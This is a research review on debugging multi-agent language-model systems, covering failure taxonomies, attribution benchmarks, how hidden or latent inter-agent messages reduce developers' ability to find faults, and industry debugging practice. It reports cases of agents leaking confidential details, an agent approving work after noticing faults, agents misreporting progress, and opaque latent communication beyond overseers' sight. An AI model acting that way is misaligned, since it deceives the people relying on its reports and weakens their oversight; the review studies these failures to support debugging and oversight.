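
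Some of these failures can be detected without reading the messages. Lead agents often filed their work before the agents they had contacted replied, which is visible from timing alone. Other failures show only in the messages. In a dispute over a service outage, a vendor's agent and a client's agent filed matching $24,000 settlements that passed all ten outcome checks. But the vendor's agent had told the client's agent what caused the outage, which it was supposed to keep confidential. The vendor could discover the leak only by reading the messages.

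Developers sometimes need logs as well as readable messages. In a legal task, an agent reported that nobody had provided an expert report, but another agent, which it had never contacted, had the report. Shekkizhar and colleagues point out that an observer can't tell an honest mistake like this from deliberate deception without checking logs of what each agent could see and do. They also found no run in which an agent went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. A false statement in one message can therefore reach the final result unchecked. A developer then needs the message to find where the statement came from and the tool records to show that it was false.

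### How far the findings reach

MAST describes a narrow and ageing set of systems. AG2, MetaGPT and ChatDev supplied 1,357 of the 1,642 traces, mostly from maths problems and small programs. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are far weaker than today's best. The choice of model greatly affects how many failure modes appear in a run. The annotator found an average of 6.9 in 200 runs with CodeLlama-7B, a small open model, compared with 2.5 for the larger Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on the same two systems. The overall percentages therefore depend partly on how many runs the researchers included from each model.

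Few of the systems resemble the product in the chip-shortage example. AppWorld and Magentic-One, a general-purpose system for web and file tasks, do have a central agent that hands work to specialists, but together they supplied only 225 traces. Cemri and colleagues tried to include Manus, a commercial agent that solved 60% of their programming tasks, but left it out because they couldn't get its full traces. Shekkizhar and colleagues study systems closer to current products, but make no claims about how often each failure occurs.

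The labels are less certain than a kappa of 0.88 suggests. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators independently labelled 536 failures using a different scheme, in which they also marked where each failure occurred. A fourth annotator then reviewed the evidence and chose the final label. All three had fully supported that label in only 35% of cases, and none had fully supported it in 19%. Finding the responsible agent and step is harder than naming the type of failure.

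Even a correct label doesn't identify the cause of a failure. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), which used MAST to study agents that consult stronger models, treats the labels as descriptions of the failures that remain, not explanations. For example, the lead agent's mistake in the chip-shortage run was giving a bad instruction, and MAST has no mode for that. The nearest label is probably "fail to ask for clarification", which puts the blame on the subagents.

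## How accurately can the faulty agent and step be found, and how much does missing text hurt?

A MAST label identifies the kind of failure in a run. To repair the system, a developer also has to know which agent went wrong and at which step. Failure attribution is the task of finding both. Researchers have tested how well language models do this with the full record of a run and with parts of it removed. These tests are the closest anyone has come to measuring what a developer loses when messages can't be read.

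### The decisive step

The usual definition comes from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* Take a failed run and replace one agent's action with a correct one. Keep everything before that step as it was, and let the later steps adjust. If the run would now succeed, the original action was a decisive error. Several actions in a run can pass this test, so Zhang and colleagues blame the earliest. Let Z be 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one, let τ be the original run, and let τ(i, t) be the run after a correction to agent i's action at step t. Then the decisive step is

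t* = min { t : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i, t)) = 0 }

and the responsible agent is the one that acted at that step.

In the chip-shortage run, a developer would probably first notice subagent A's mistaken search for "semiconductor shortage 2026", which ignores the causes of the 2021 shortage. Correcting that search might well fix the report, since subagent B was already looking into current supply. But correcting the lead agent's instruction would also fix it, and the instruction came earlier, so the decisive step is the model call in which the lead agent divided the task. A developer who only improved how the subagents search would leave the bad instruction in place.

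An early mistake can also be harmless. If subagent A had first searched for potato chips, noticed the mistake, and searched again, correcting the first search would save a few seconds and leave the report unchanged.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive step differently, as the one where failure becomes inevitable. If a later agent has the explicit job of catching an error and misses it, that agent gets the blame, because the run could still have been saved until then. Suppose the research product had a checking agent meant to confirm that the findings covered the whole question. Zhang and colleagues would still blame the lead agent's instruction, while Chen and colleagues would blame the checker. Even without a checker, one could argue that the lead agent should have noticed the gap when it merged the findings. People could therefore agree that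 the lead agent was responsible but disagree about whether the decisive step came at the start of the run or at the end.

### Who&When

Zhang and colleagues built Who&When, the first benchmark for finding the faulty agent and step, from 184 failed runs of 127 systems. An algorithm called CaptainAgent generated 126 of the systems, each for a single task, and the benchmark includes one run from each. The other 58 runs came from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of agents. The systems had to answer questions that required steps such as searching the web and reading files. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the runs, about 27 minutes per run, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels before they discussed them.

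The researchers then asked GPT-4o to find the responsible agent and the decisive step in three ways. In the all-at-once method, the model reads the whole log and names both. In the step-by-step method, it sees one more step at a time and stops at the first step it considers a mistake. In binary search, it decides which half of the log contains the mistake and repeats this on the chosen half until one step is left. The table averages the published results over the two kinds of system, with and without the correct answer to the task.

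| Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| All-at-once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Step-by-step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

Reading the whole log helped the model find the faulty agent, probably because it could compare what all the agents had done. But with the whole log, it found the exact faulty step less often than random guessing would. All three methods got worse as the logs got longer, and their step accuracy was close to zero on Magentic-One's longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps.

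Who&When records what each agent wrote but not the full input it received, such as its instructions and the exact history it could see. Chen and colleagues reviewed the 184 cases and judged that in at least 21% of them, a developer couldn't reliably find the cause of the failure from the outputs alone.

### TraceElephant

To fill this gap, Chen and colleagues built TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failed runs with complete traces. They placed a program between each system and its language model to record every request and response. Of the failures, 85 came from Captain-Agent, a team-building system that Who&When also used, and 91 came from Magentic-One. The other 44 came from SWE-Agent, a single programming agent whose planning and tool-use modules count as separate components.

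Three annotators first labelled the traces independently. Their agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step on Krippendorff's alpha, which is read like Cohen's kappa. They then settled the doubtful cases by discussion.

The main attribution method is an agent run with GPT-4o. It can look through the outputs of every step, open the full input and output of any one step, and submit an answer. It identified the right agent in 65.9% of runs and the right step in 30.3% when it also had the correct answer to the task, or the test results for programming tasks. Without that information, the figures were 59.1% and 26.1%. Letting it replay part of a run with a correction raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%.

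Early mistakes were especially hard to find in Magentic-One, which, like the chip-shortage product, has a central agent. When the decisive step was in the first third of a run, attribution was correct only 8% of the time, compared with 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last. Chen and colleagues suggest that a bad plan or assignment may cause no visible problems until much later. Magentic-One's failures also cluster in the early steps, where the method is least accurate.

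Central planners and coordinators caused only 18% to 29% of the failures, depending on the system. Agents that browse the web, edit code or otherwise act on the outside world caused about half or more. This fits with the MAST failures, most of which a developer could notice from tool records or timing.

### What the ablation measures

In an ablation, Chen and colleagues removed two parts of the trace, the metadata and the inputs, to see how much each contributes. The metadata describe the whole system, including each agent's standing instructions and tools and the program's code. The inputs are everything an agent received at a given step. The table shows the accuracy of the main method, which searches the trace, and of a single reading of the whole trace.

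| Available record | Agent (searching) | Step (searching) | Agent (all-at-once) | Step (all-at-once) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% | 62% | 28% |
| Without metadata | 57% | 23% | 55% | 21% |
| Without inputs | 56% | 19% | 54% | 18% |
| Without both | 54% | 17% | 51% | 16% |

Chen and colleagues report that full traces improve accuracy by up to 76%. This is a relative gain; accuracy rises 13 percentage points, from 17% to 30%. In a set of 220 failed runs, the method would find the right step in about 66 with the full trace, 42 without the inputs, and 37 with both the inputs and the metadata removed.

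They also conclude that missing information hurts step attribution more than agent attribution, because the relative gain for agents is only 22%. But the absolute losses are almost the same, at 13 and 12 points. A developer who only wants to know which agent to fix would therefore lose about as many correct answers as one who wants the exact step.

The loss from removing inputs doesn't measure the harm from opaque messages, because in one respect the ablation removes too much. An agent's input includes messages from other agents, but also the original task and other context that the system adds. A developer whose agents exchange encrypted messages would still have the user's question and the instructions the developer wrote.

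In another respect, removing the inputs removes too little, because the outputs stay in the trace and a message from one agent to another is part of the sender's output. If Chen and colleagues removed the inputs from the chip-shortage trace, "Research the semiconductor shortage" would disappear from the subagents' records but remain readable in the lead agent's. Encryption would hide it in both places. The 44 SWE-Agent runs complicate the comparison further, because SWE-Agent is a single agent and sends no messages to other agents.

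The 11-point loss from removing inputs is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on how much opaque messages would reduce accuracy. Chen and colleagues didn't run a direct test, which would hide only the messages between agents, on both the sending and receiving sides, and leave the prompts, tool records and final answer readable.

### Removing all the text

Zhu and Pu (2026), in *TelemetrySuffBench*, went further and blanked out all the content in 218 of the TraceElephant runs, including tool calls and their results. They kept the type, status and order of the events and the links between them. Five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, found the decisive step in 9.6% to 24.3% of runs when they had the content, and in none when they didn't. Even the scores with content were below Chen and colleagues' 30%, possibly because Zhu and Pu shortened each request to 3,000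 characters.

This is a worst case for opaque messages, since encryption would normally leave many tool records readable. By contrast, Chen and colleagues reached 17% using only outputs and tool logs, which suggests that those records help considerably in finding the fault.

Zhu and Pu also generated 312 artificial traces, 216 of them with a planted fault. In each faulty trace, one component picks a reference to the wrong record, later components follow the reference correctly, and the damage appears only when the system updates that record. With complete traces, the models found the origin in 33.8% to 97.2% of the faulty runs. Zhu and Pu then removed every field without a direct equivalent in OpenTelemetry's conventions. The models could still tell almost perfectly whether a run had failed, but they found the origin at most 0.5% of the time, and in 99% of cases they instead named the step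 where the damage appeared.

The artificial traces favour this result because Zhu and Pu created the faults in pairs that differed only in where the bad decision was made. Once that decision was hidden, no reader could tell the two faults in a pair apart. These traces don't show how often real failures are like this, but the chip-shortage run, in which every call succeeded, is a real example.

The models also often failed to report that a trace was ambiguous. Zhu and Pu gave them traces that fitted two different origins equally well and told them to report insufficient evidence in such cases. Claude Opus 5 still named a single origin in 12.5% of these traces and GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.4%, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max did so every time. Asking the models to rule out the alternatives first helped three of the five, but not DeepSeek or Qwen. Hidden text can therefore lead an automated debugger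 to give a confident wrong answer, and a team that trusts it will spend time repairing an agent that worked correctly.

Readable text is less useful for finding a fault when the reader can't tell which agent produced it. When Zhu and Pu kept the faulty decision and its supporting evidence but hid which component had acted, the models found the origin in 5.6% to 61.8% of cases, compared with 86.1% to 100% when they could also see the component. *Auditable Agents* (2026) reports that once all signs of identity are gone, ordinary methods attribute text to the right agent in at most about 4% of cases, while tracing signals embedded in the text raise this to between 21% and 24%. OpenAI's encrypted messages avoid this problem because the developer can still see who sent and received each message.

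### Newer methods

Researchers have improved on the 2025 results considerably. The table shows step accuracy on Who&When, where most of them test their methods.

| Method | Language model | Magentic-One runs | Generated systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step (2025) | GPT-4o | 8.8% | 15.3% |
| Error-propagation modelling (October 2026) | GPT-4o | 32.8% | 50.0% |
| ReCast (October 2026) | Qwen3.5-27B | 33.3% | 45.4% |
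| All-at-once, rerun in November 2026 with answers | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.4% | 39.7% |
| CoLFA (November 2026), with answers | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 32.8% | 52.4% |

"With answers" means the model also had the correct answer to the task, which makes attribution easier. The three new methods each find the decisive step in about 19 of the 58 Magentic-One runs. A better model alone made little difference there. Claude Sonnet 5.5, reading the whole log at once, found the decisive step in two runs.

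In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) map which earlier outputs each step used, then trace back from the step where the failure becomes visible, usually the final answer. Their method then works forward, marking where an error entered, which steps only passed it on, and where an agent corrected it. It also looks for loops in which agents keep repeating an approach that isn't working. This leaves up to four candidates, and the model judges which correction would have made the run succeed, without replaying it. In the chip-shortage run, the method should mark the instruction as the source of the error, the subagents' findings as passing it on, and the report as the place where it became visible.

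*CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) also works back from the final result. It keeps the steps connected to that result by handoffs between agents, or by distinctive numbers, names and quotations that recur in the log. The model can then compare an instruction with the work that followed from it, and tell whether the instruction was wrong or the receiver misread it. This takes about 7,000 to 11,000 tokens per run, fewer than reading the full log once. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also found that narrowing the search helps. Filtering out unsuspicious steps beforehand improved six attribution methods on Who&When by an average of 7.7 percentage points for finding the step and 11.2 for finding the agent.

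*ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) feeds the log to a language model and uses the model's internal vectors instead of asking it for a verdict. A small network trained on labelled failures uses those vectors to rank the steps by how likely each is to be decisive. The vectors come from the debugger's own model, which still needs a readable log to produce them.

Scores from different benchmarks aren't comparable. In *ASCon*, Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) trained a small network that represents each step using information about neighbouring steps and the agent that took it. The network found 63.3% of faulty steps on TracerTraj, a benchmark with training examples from the same collection, but only 20.1% on Who&When without further training. When Jiang and colleagues gave the network's predictions to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, that model's step accuracy on Who&When rose from 22.3% to 43.5%.

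Progress has been slower on TraceElephant. Jin and colleagues report that ReCast scored 35.7% on the Captain-Agent runs and 27.0% on the Magentic-One runs, compared with 31.0% and 25.9% for ASCon. Chen and colleagues' own method, when given the correct answers, had scored 30.6% and 30.8% on the same two sets of runs. The set-ups differ somewhat, but these scores show no large jump like the one on Who&When. Long runs are also still difficult. Luo and colleagues tested CoLFA on LongRCA, a set of 1,140 failures averaging 156 steps, and it found the exact step in 22% to 24% of them.

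Several of the new methods get much of their accuracy from following information between agents. When Liao and colleagues switched off the part that traces errors from step to step, accuracy fell from 32.8% to 1.7% on Magentic-One and from 50.0% to 13.5% on the generated systems. Most of the links this part follows are messages between agents, and the model has to read each message to judge whether the message introduced an error or repeated one. CoLFA could still use sender and receiver labels if messages were encrypted, but it couldn't match a number in a message with the same number in a later step. Opaque messages may therefore hurt these methods more than Chen and colleagues' ablation suggests, because the method in that ablation wasn't specifically designed to trace information between agents. None of these studies tested this by hiding the messages.

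### Does text matter if accuracy is low anyway?

Even with full text, the best methods fail to find the decisive step at least half the time on Who&When and more often on TraceElephant. A vendor that wants to hide messages could argue that readable messages help so little that developers wouldn't lose much without them.

These scores count only the exact step as correct, while a developer may only need to know roughly where to look. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on Magentic-One, the all-at-once method came within five steps of the right one in 43% of runs, although it rarely found the exact step. The five steps ReCast ranked most suspicious included the decisive one in 78% of TraceElephant's Captain-Agent runs. Many of these runs are short, though, which makes the step easier to guess. A single random guess was right about 13% of the time, so five would probably succeed in around half the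 runs.

There may also be no single right step. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently marked every step they thought had contributed to failure in 289 runs. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one. Models then ranked the steps, and their rankings were compared with the experts' votes. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on Magentic-One runs, where a random ranking scored 0.13, and 0.79 on generated systems, where a random ranking scored 0.31. The paper attributes the poor results on earlier benchmarks to the assumption that each failure has one cause.

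This probably overstates the disagreement. Their experts could mark as many steps as they liked, so some of the steps marked by only one expert may be minor faults that the other two didn't think worth listing. Chen and colleagues' annotators had to choose one step each, and agreed fairly well. Still, a method gets no credit for naming a reasonable alternative to the official step, so the published accuracies probably understate how useful the answers are.

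The vendor's argument also relies on the wrong number, because the value of the text depends on how much worse attribution gets without it. In TraceElephant, removing the inputs and metadata reduced the number of steps the main method identified correctly by more than 40%. A team with many failed runs can tolerate individual errors if it pools the results. Zhang and colleagues found that all three of their methods correctly identified which Magentic-One agent caused the most failures, though they were often wrong about single runs. Pooling works when the errors vary from run to run. But in Zhu and Pu's artificial traces, nearly all the models without the text chose the step where the damage appeared, and collecting more runs wouldn't correct that error.

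The low scores limit how much automated attribution can add to the case for readable messages. A tool that names the wrong step in at least half of the failures can suggest where to start, but somebody still has to check the trace.

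## How do teams debug multi-agent products in practice?

Engineers at several companies have described how they debug their own multi-agent products, and researchers have interviewed developers and watched them work. Most of these developers read what their agents wrote and complain that there is far too much of it.

### Anthropic's Research product

In the system Anthropic described in June 2025, the lead agent saves its research plan to memory, because the software cuts off any history beyond 200,000 tokens. It starts three to five subagents in parallel, reads their results and decides whether to start more. A separate agent then matches the claims in the report to sources. The lead agent can't correct its subagents while they work, so a subagent given a bad task description may waste its whole run.

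With Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents, the system beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal test. But the multi-agent system uses about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, compared with about 4 times for a single agent, so repeating a failed run takes nearly four times as many tokens as it would with a single agent.

The engineers found some faults by building simulations with the product's exact prompts and tools, then watching the agents work step by step. Human testers caught others, such as the agents' tendency to choose content farms (sites written to rank highly in search engines) over academic papers. The table lists some of the faults, Anthropic's changes, and the evidence a developer would still have if the messages between agents were unreadable.

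| Fault | Evidence without the messages | Anthropic's change |
|---|---|---|
| 50 subagents for a simple question | The user's question and the number of subagents | Rules on effort, such as one agent and 3–10 tool calls for a simple fact |
| Overlong search queries | The queries | Advice to start with short, broad queries |
| Wrong choice of tool | The tools' names and results | Clearer tool descriptions and rules for choosing |
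| Reliance on content farms | The web addresses the agents opened | Advice on judging sources |
| Vague task descriptions | Several subagents running the same searches | More detailed task descriptions |

Vague task descriptions are the only one of these problems that starts in a message between agents, and even they leave some evidence in the searches. To debug the other problems, a developer mostly needs readable tool records.

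Full tracing let Anthropic diagnose why its agents missed obvious information, but the company doesn't say what the cause was. Its account is therefore good evidence that tracing helps with debugging, but only weak evidence that the message text itself does.

### What structure alone can diagnose

Anthropic monitors decision patterns and interactions but leaves out the contents of individual conversations to protect users' privacy. This might suggest that developers can manage without readable messages.

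The structure of a run can show that a lead agent started 12 subagents, that one of them searched 40 times, or that runs became longer after a software update. Over thousands of runs, it can reveal patterns that nobody would notice by reading a few. But it can't show whether 12 subagents were too many for the question, or whether a subagent misread a clear instruction or followed a vague one. Monitoring "decision patterns" may also involve more than structure, because software that sorts agents' decisions into types might have to process the text even if no person reads it. Anthropic doesn't explain how its monitoring works.

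Anthropic's engineers could also read everything in their simulations. If monitoring showed that subagents often duplicated each other's searches, an engineer could try to reproduce the problem in a simulation with an invented question and read the task descriptions. This protects users' privacy and requires readable messages only during testing. It won't catch every fault, because agents behave differently from run to run. If a vendor encrypts the messages, its customers can't read them even in a test.

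### Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent investigates faults in cloud services. SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running. *Context Engineering Lessons from Building Azure SRE Agent* (2025), by a team member who posts as sanchitmehta, describes an early design with a specialist agent for each Azure service. When an investigation crossed into another service, the specialist passed control, its context and its results to another agent.

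The design worked on a small scale but failed with more than 50 specialists. Problems that needed more than four handoffs almost always failed. Some agents passed work back and forth without making progress, and some investigated symptoms in their own service while the cause was elsewhere. Confused output from one agent also misled later agents. A developer could count handoffs and spot loops without any text, but would probably have to read the agents' output to see how one had misled another.

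The team tried automatic loop detection and limits on handoffs, then replaced the specialists with a few generalists and put the specialist knowledge in files that any agent could open. Reliability improved, and the team fixed many of the communication failures by reducing how much the agents communicated. Developers of a product with fewer handoffs have less reason to care whether those handoffs are readable.

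sanchitmehta's *The Agent that investigates itself* (2026) describes a product that still starts subagents for some investigations. Its engineers used to read low-scoring investigations and then correct a prompt, repair a tool or add a safeguard, but they could review only about 50 of the 10,000 the agent handled each week. After the team gave the agent access to its own source code, the engineers started most of their investigations by asking the agent.

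In one case, an alarm indicated that the system was reusing less cached text than usual, which makes model calls more expensive. The agent assigned subagents to check the alarm and the cache separately. Part of the alarm was false, because calls to one small model averaged about 180 tokens and were too short for its cache, which required at least 4,096. But for Claude Opus, the share of tokens read from the cache had fallen from about 70% to 48% within a week. A programmer had changed the order of text in the prompts, so they no longer began with the same reusable passage. The monitoring data showed the fall, but the agent had to read the code change to find the cause.

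The agent also now groups each day's errors and proposes fixes, which engineers review. This reduced errors such as timeouts and malformed requests by more than 80% in two weeks. Such errors produce error codes and come from ordinary code, so the team could probably have fixed them even if its agents' messages had been unreadable.

Cognition has had different problems with Devin, its programming agent. A lead Devin can divide a large task among other Devins. Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, reports that lead agents gave overly detailed instructions about code they didn't know well, and assumed that their subagents had information they had never received. Subagents also failed to pass on discoveries that would have helped the others. To find such a fault, a developer has to compare a message's text with what its sender and receiver knew. Yan describes all the remaining problems as problems of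 communication, so message text is probably more useful to Cognition than to the Azure team.

### The debugging loop

Debugging usually starts with test results that mark some runs as failures. *Insights Generator* (2026) reports that practitioners then read the traces of a few failed runs and form hypotheses. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) describes the rest as a loop in which developers try a fix, learn more about the error from the result, and try again. In the chip-shortage example, the loop might run as follows.

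| Step | What the developer does | Is message text indispensable? |
|---|---|---|
| Find a bad run | Notices that the report never explains why carmakers ran short | No |
| Read the handoffs | Sees that both subagents received "Research the semiconductor shortage" | Yes |
| Form a hypothesis | Suspects that the instruction was too vague | Only to rule out that the subagents ignored a good instruction |
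| Edit | Changes the lead agent's prompt, or rewrites the task descriptions | Only to rewrite a message |
| Replay | Checks whether the lead agent now divides the task and the report improves | Only to check the task descriptions directly |

A developer can rewrite a message between agents to test whether it caused a failure, but this doesn't fix the product, because the lead agent will write a new message next time. For example, if rewriting two task descriptions produces a good report, the developer knows to work on how the lead agent writes them. The developer can't make this kind of edit when the messages are ciphertext or lists of vectors. They could still change the lead agent's prompt, but without knowing what the agent wrote before.

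An engineer at Anthropic used the loop on a team of three agents that plan, write and test software and communicate by leaving files for each other. The testing agent found real faults, then decided they didn't matter and approved the work. Over several rounds, the engineer read the testing agent's logs, looked for judgements that seemed wrong, and changed its prompt to correct them. Records of the tests might have shown that the approval was wrong, but the engineer needed the agent's written reasoning to see that it had noticed the faults and dismissed them. That reasoning may not be part of any message to another agent, so a vendor could encrypt the messages and leave the reasoning readable, or do the reverse.

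### Reading and editing messages with AGDebugger

Epperson and colleagues interviewed five Microsoft developers who had built multi-agent systems. The developers saved all the agents' messages to one text file and read it after the run. A single task could produce 50 to 100 messages or more. To test a change, they had to restart the task from the beginning, and the original error might not come back.

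The researchers then built AGDebugger, which saves the state of every agent before each message. A developer can return to an earlier message, rewrite it, and let the agents continue from there, while the original run stays available for comparison. The tool can't undo actions in the outside world, such as sending an email.

Fourteen people at Microsoft tried AGDebugger on two failed runs of Magentic-One, a general-purpose agent team. In one run, the agents had to find how many at bats the New York Yankees player with the most walks had in the 1977 season. That run's log had 71 messages and 6,368 words, and the other run's log was slightly longer. Six of the participants had 15 minutes per run to look for errors, and they read for about ten minutes before editing anything. Reading the shorter log in full would take about 27 minutes at 240 words a minute, so they probably skimmed it.

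The other eight received a list of the errors and had 30 minutes to steer one run to the right answer. Of their 24 edits, 14 made an instruction more specific. One participant replaced a request to identify the player with an instruction to sort the table by walks and use the first row. Anthropic repaired its vague task descriptions in a similar way.

Only two of the eight got the right answer, and both had edited messages near the start of the run. Some failures came from not knowing the system. For example, participants told the web agent to visit three sites, although it could handle only one task per instruction. Everyone in the study had the messages, so it can't show how much the text helped, but it does show that developers with readable messages can still fail to repair a run within half an hour. *DoVer* (2025) also notes that editing and replaying runs by hand often works but is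 hard to scale.

### Slow reruns and uncertain credit

A rerun can take a long time and still leave the developer unsure. For *XAGEN*, Wang, Koh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 practitioners at a multinational company, most of them developers. One sometimes waited ten minutes to check a fix. Another said agents often run to the end even when something has clearly gone wrong, so the wait may produce nothing useful.

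When a developer repairs an agent and reruns the task, the rerun may succeed by chance. *Repair or Resample?* argues that repeating the whole task mixes the effect of the repair with chance variation. It recommends keeping the run's history up to the edit and checking whether the original fault has gone as well as whether the final answer is right. Vendors add to the uncertainty when they update their models. Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people who build software-engineering agents and surveyed 80 more for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, and found that an update can change how an agent plans and uses tools even when its developers have changed nothing.

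Repeated tests help, but detecting a small improvement takes many of them. Anthropic started with about 20 test questions, and says that an early change to a prompt might raise the success rate from 30% to 80%. On 20 questions, that would mean 16 successes instead of 6, which would almost never happen by luck. An increase from 30% to 40% would mean only 8 successes instead of 6, and a change that did nothing would produce 8 or more about 23% of the time. At ten minutes per run, 20 runs take over three hours one after another.

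Reading messages can replace some of these tests. Suppose the developer in the chip-shortage example tells the lead agent to give each subagent a separate objective. The developer can immediately check whether it did so by reading the next run's task descriptions. If the descriptions are unreadable, the developer has to infer this from the subagents' searches or from scores over many runs. Either way, the developer needs more than one run to find out whether the reports have become reliably better.

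Developers also want to know which agents contribute to a good result. One practitioner interviewed for *XAGEN*, who worked with three agents in a loop, asked how to divide the credit among them and said nobody knew. Another suspected that in a team of five agents, perhaps two did the work and the rest only checked it. This matters when a team wants to remove an agent or give it a cheaper model.

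In the chip-shortage example, a developer could compare subagent A's findings with the final report and see which ones the lead agent used. If the findings were opaque, the developer might have to remove subagent A and run the system repeatedly to see whether the reports got worse. Even when the findings are readable, it can be hard to tell how much each agent contributed, because an agent that only confirms a finding may still have stopped the lead agent from dropping it.

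### Developers ask for summaries

For *DiLLS* (2026), Sheng, Lin and colleagues interviewed eight people who build multi-agent systems. These developers usually started with an overview of the run, then looked for the failure, then read around it to understand how it happened. All eight found getting the overview mentally demanding. Some took notes or reconstructed the agents' plan by hand, and one often had to work out whether the agents had followed their plan, because the logs didn't record it. The developers wanted summaries whose level of detail depended on the question.

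Researchers built a tool called DiLLS that prompts the agents to report on their plans and progress and summarises what each agent did. The developer can start with the overall plan, open a single action, and then read the raw log. Twelve developers each spent 20 minutes on a failed Magentic-One run with DiLLS and 20 minutes on another with only the chronological log.

| Measure | Raw log | DiLLS |
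|---|---|---|
| Failures found per person | 2.25 | 3.67 |
| Confidence, out of 5 | 3.42 | 4.50 |
| Share of failures found by all three people who saw the case | 20% | 58% |

There was no list of correct answers, so some of the additional failures may not have been real. The higher agreement among the three people is mildly reassuring, but a misleading summary could have led them all to the same mistake.

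XAGEN draws a multi-agent run as a flowchart and has a language model judge each result. The eight people who tested it rated it above raw logs combined with a commercial dashboard, though several still found the agents' output too dense. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), 20 people answered questions about programming agents' runs. They understood the runs and located errors better with a visual version of the trace than with the agent's normal display.

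People who use agents, like those who build them, have trouble working out what happened in a run. For *Atlas* (2026), Suh, Zhang and colleagues interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers who give agents long tasks. Most reported spending at least an hour making sense of a run. Asking the agent for a summary helped only partly, because participants didn't always know which decisions to ask about.

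People can't read everything the largest systems produce. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes an experiment at Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, in which thousands of agents built a web browser. The agents made about 10 million tool calls in a week. At one second per call, a person would need almost four months without sleep to read them all. The team logged every message, action and command output, read some by hand and used its own AI tool to search the rest for patterns.

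Users may also want to follow the agents' work. PagerDuty (2026) built a system that investigates outages by giving each possible cause to a separate subagent. The engineers who use it want to see these investigations as they run, so they can add information or stop a pointless one. Short progress reports would meet this need even if the full messages stayed hidden.

Developers may need only summaries for most runs, but whatever writes a summary has to get its information from the agents, and the summary can be wrong. In the DiLLS study, one participant saw that the agents had reported progress under a revised plan, although they had only found the same article again and still hadn't extracted the information they needed. She opened the detailed records and concluded that the agents were judging their progress without considering everything they had already found. She suggested keeping a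 record of progress across all the plans. Without the detailed records, she could have seen that the reported progress was doubtful, but she would have had much less evidence to explain why the agents reported it.

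## How much computation do compressed and latent messages save?

Shorter messages would also help developers who complain that their agents write too much, so compressed text can save computation and still suit the people who debug. Latent messages save more computation, but they leave developers no text to read.

### Shorter text and fewer messages

PACT, which cuts each message to an action, the evidence behind it and a result, reduced total token use by 38.7% on average. Huang and colleagues tested it with three Qwen3 models against three common arrangements of text agents, and it performed about as well or better. In one test, two copies of Qwen3-32B each held half the paragraphs they needed to answer a question. They used 4,821 tokens per question with PACT and 8,857 when the shared history kept the full text of every message. Their answers also matched the correct ones more closely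 with PACT, scoring 61.5 out of 100, up from 50.1. PACT's messages stay readable, though they leave out the sender's reasoning.

In the programming tool SWE-agent, PACT also cut the tokens used per solved problem by 47% without changing how many problems the tool solved. In OpenHands, another programming tool, the saving was 10%, and the tool solved more problems. SWE-agent is a single agent, so its savings come from shortening its own history rather than messages between agents.

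Shorter messages don't always save tokens. When the two agents in the split-evidence test sent only their work product, without explanation, they took more turns and used about three times as many tokens as with other strategies. Huang and colleagues think the missing text included the cues agents use to decide when to stop.

Developers can also change the format of messages. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that replacing prose with structured text raises accuracy and reduces token use without any training. It also describes Optima, a method that trains models to write messages that are effective, short and readable. Training for brevity alone might lead agents to use a private shorthand, and rewarding readability as well is one way to prevent that.

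Another option is to send fewer messages. *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that removing a fifth of the agents and a quarter of the links between them cut token use by 25.1%. Average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 89.63% to 90.71%. Removing 40% of the agents saved 42.6% of the tokens but lowered average accuracy to 88.71%, largely because scores on a coding benchmark fell by 6.5 points. The remaining messages are ordinary text, and a developer has fewer of them to read.

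### How LatentMAS passes on a cache

Latent messages are possible because of the way a language model uses what it has already read. Each layer of the network adds a key vector and a value vector to the KV cache for every token. To process a new token, the layer computes a query vector, compares it with all the stored keys, and takes a weighted average of the stored values:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

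Here d is the length of a key, and softmax turns the comparisons into weights that add up to 1. The model doesn't go back to the earlier words, so a model given the keys and values for a text behaves as if it had read the text.

*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) uses this property in LatentMAS, a system whose agents are all copies of one model. One agent passes a message to another as follows.

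1. The sender reads its instructions and the question, which fills its KV cache.
2. A model normally converts the output of its last layer into a word and reads that word as its next input. LatentMAS skips the word and feeds the output vector h straight back in. Output vectors have different statistics from input vectors, so it first multiplies h by a correction matrix, which it calculates once from the model's existing weights.
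3. The sender repeats this for a fixed number of steps, up to 80 in the experiments. Each step adds keys and values to the cache.
4. The software copies the sender's cache from every layer and places it before the receiver's own cache.
5. The receiver does its own latent steps and passes on its cache in turn. Only the last agent writes its answer in words.

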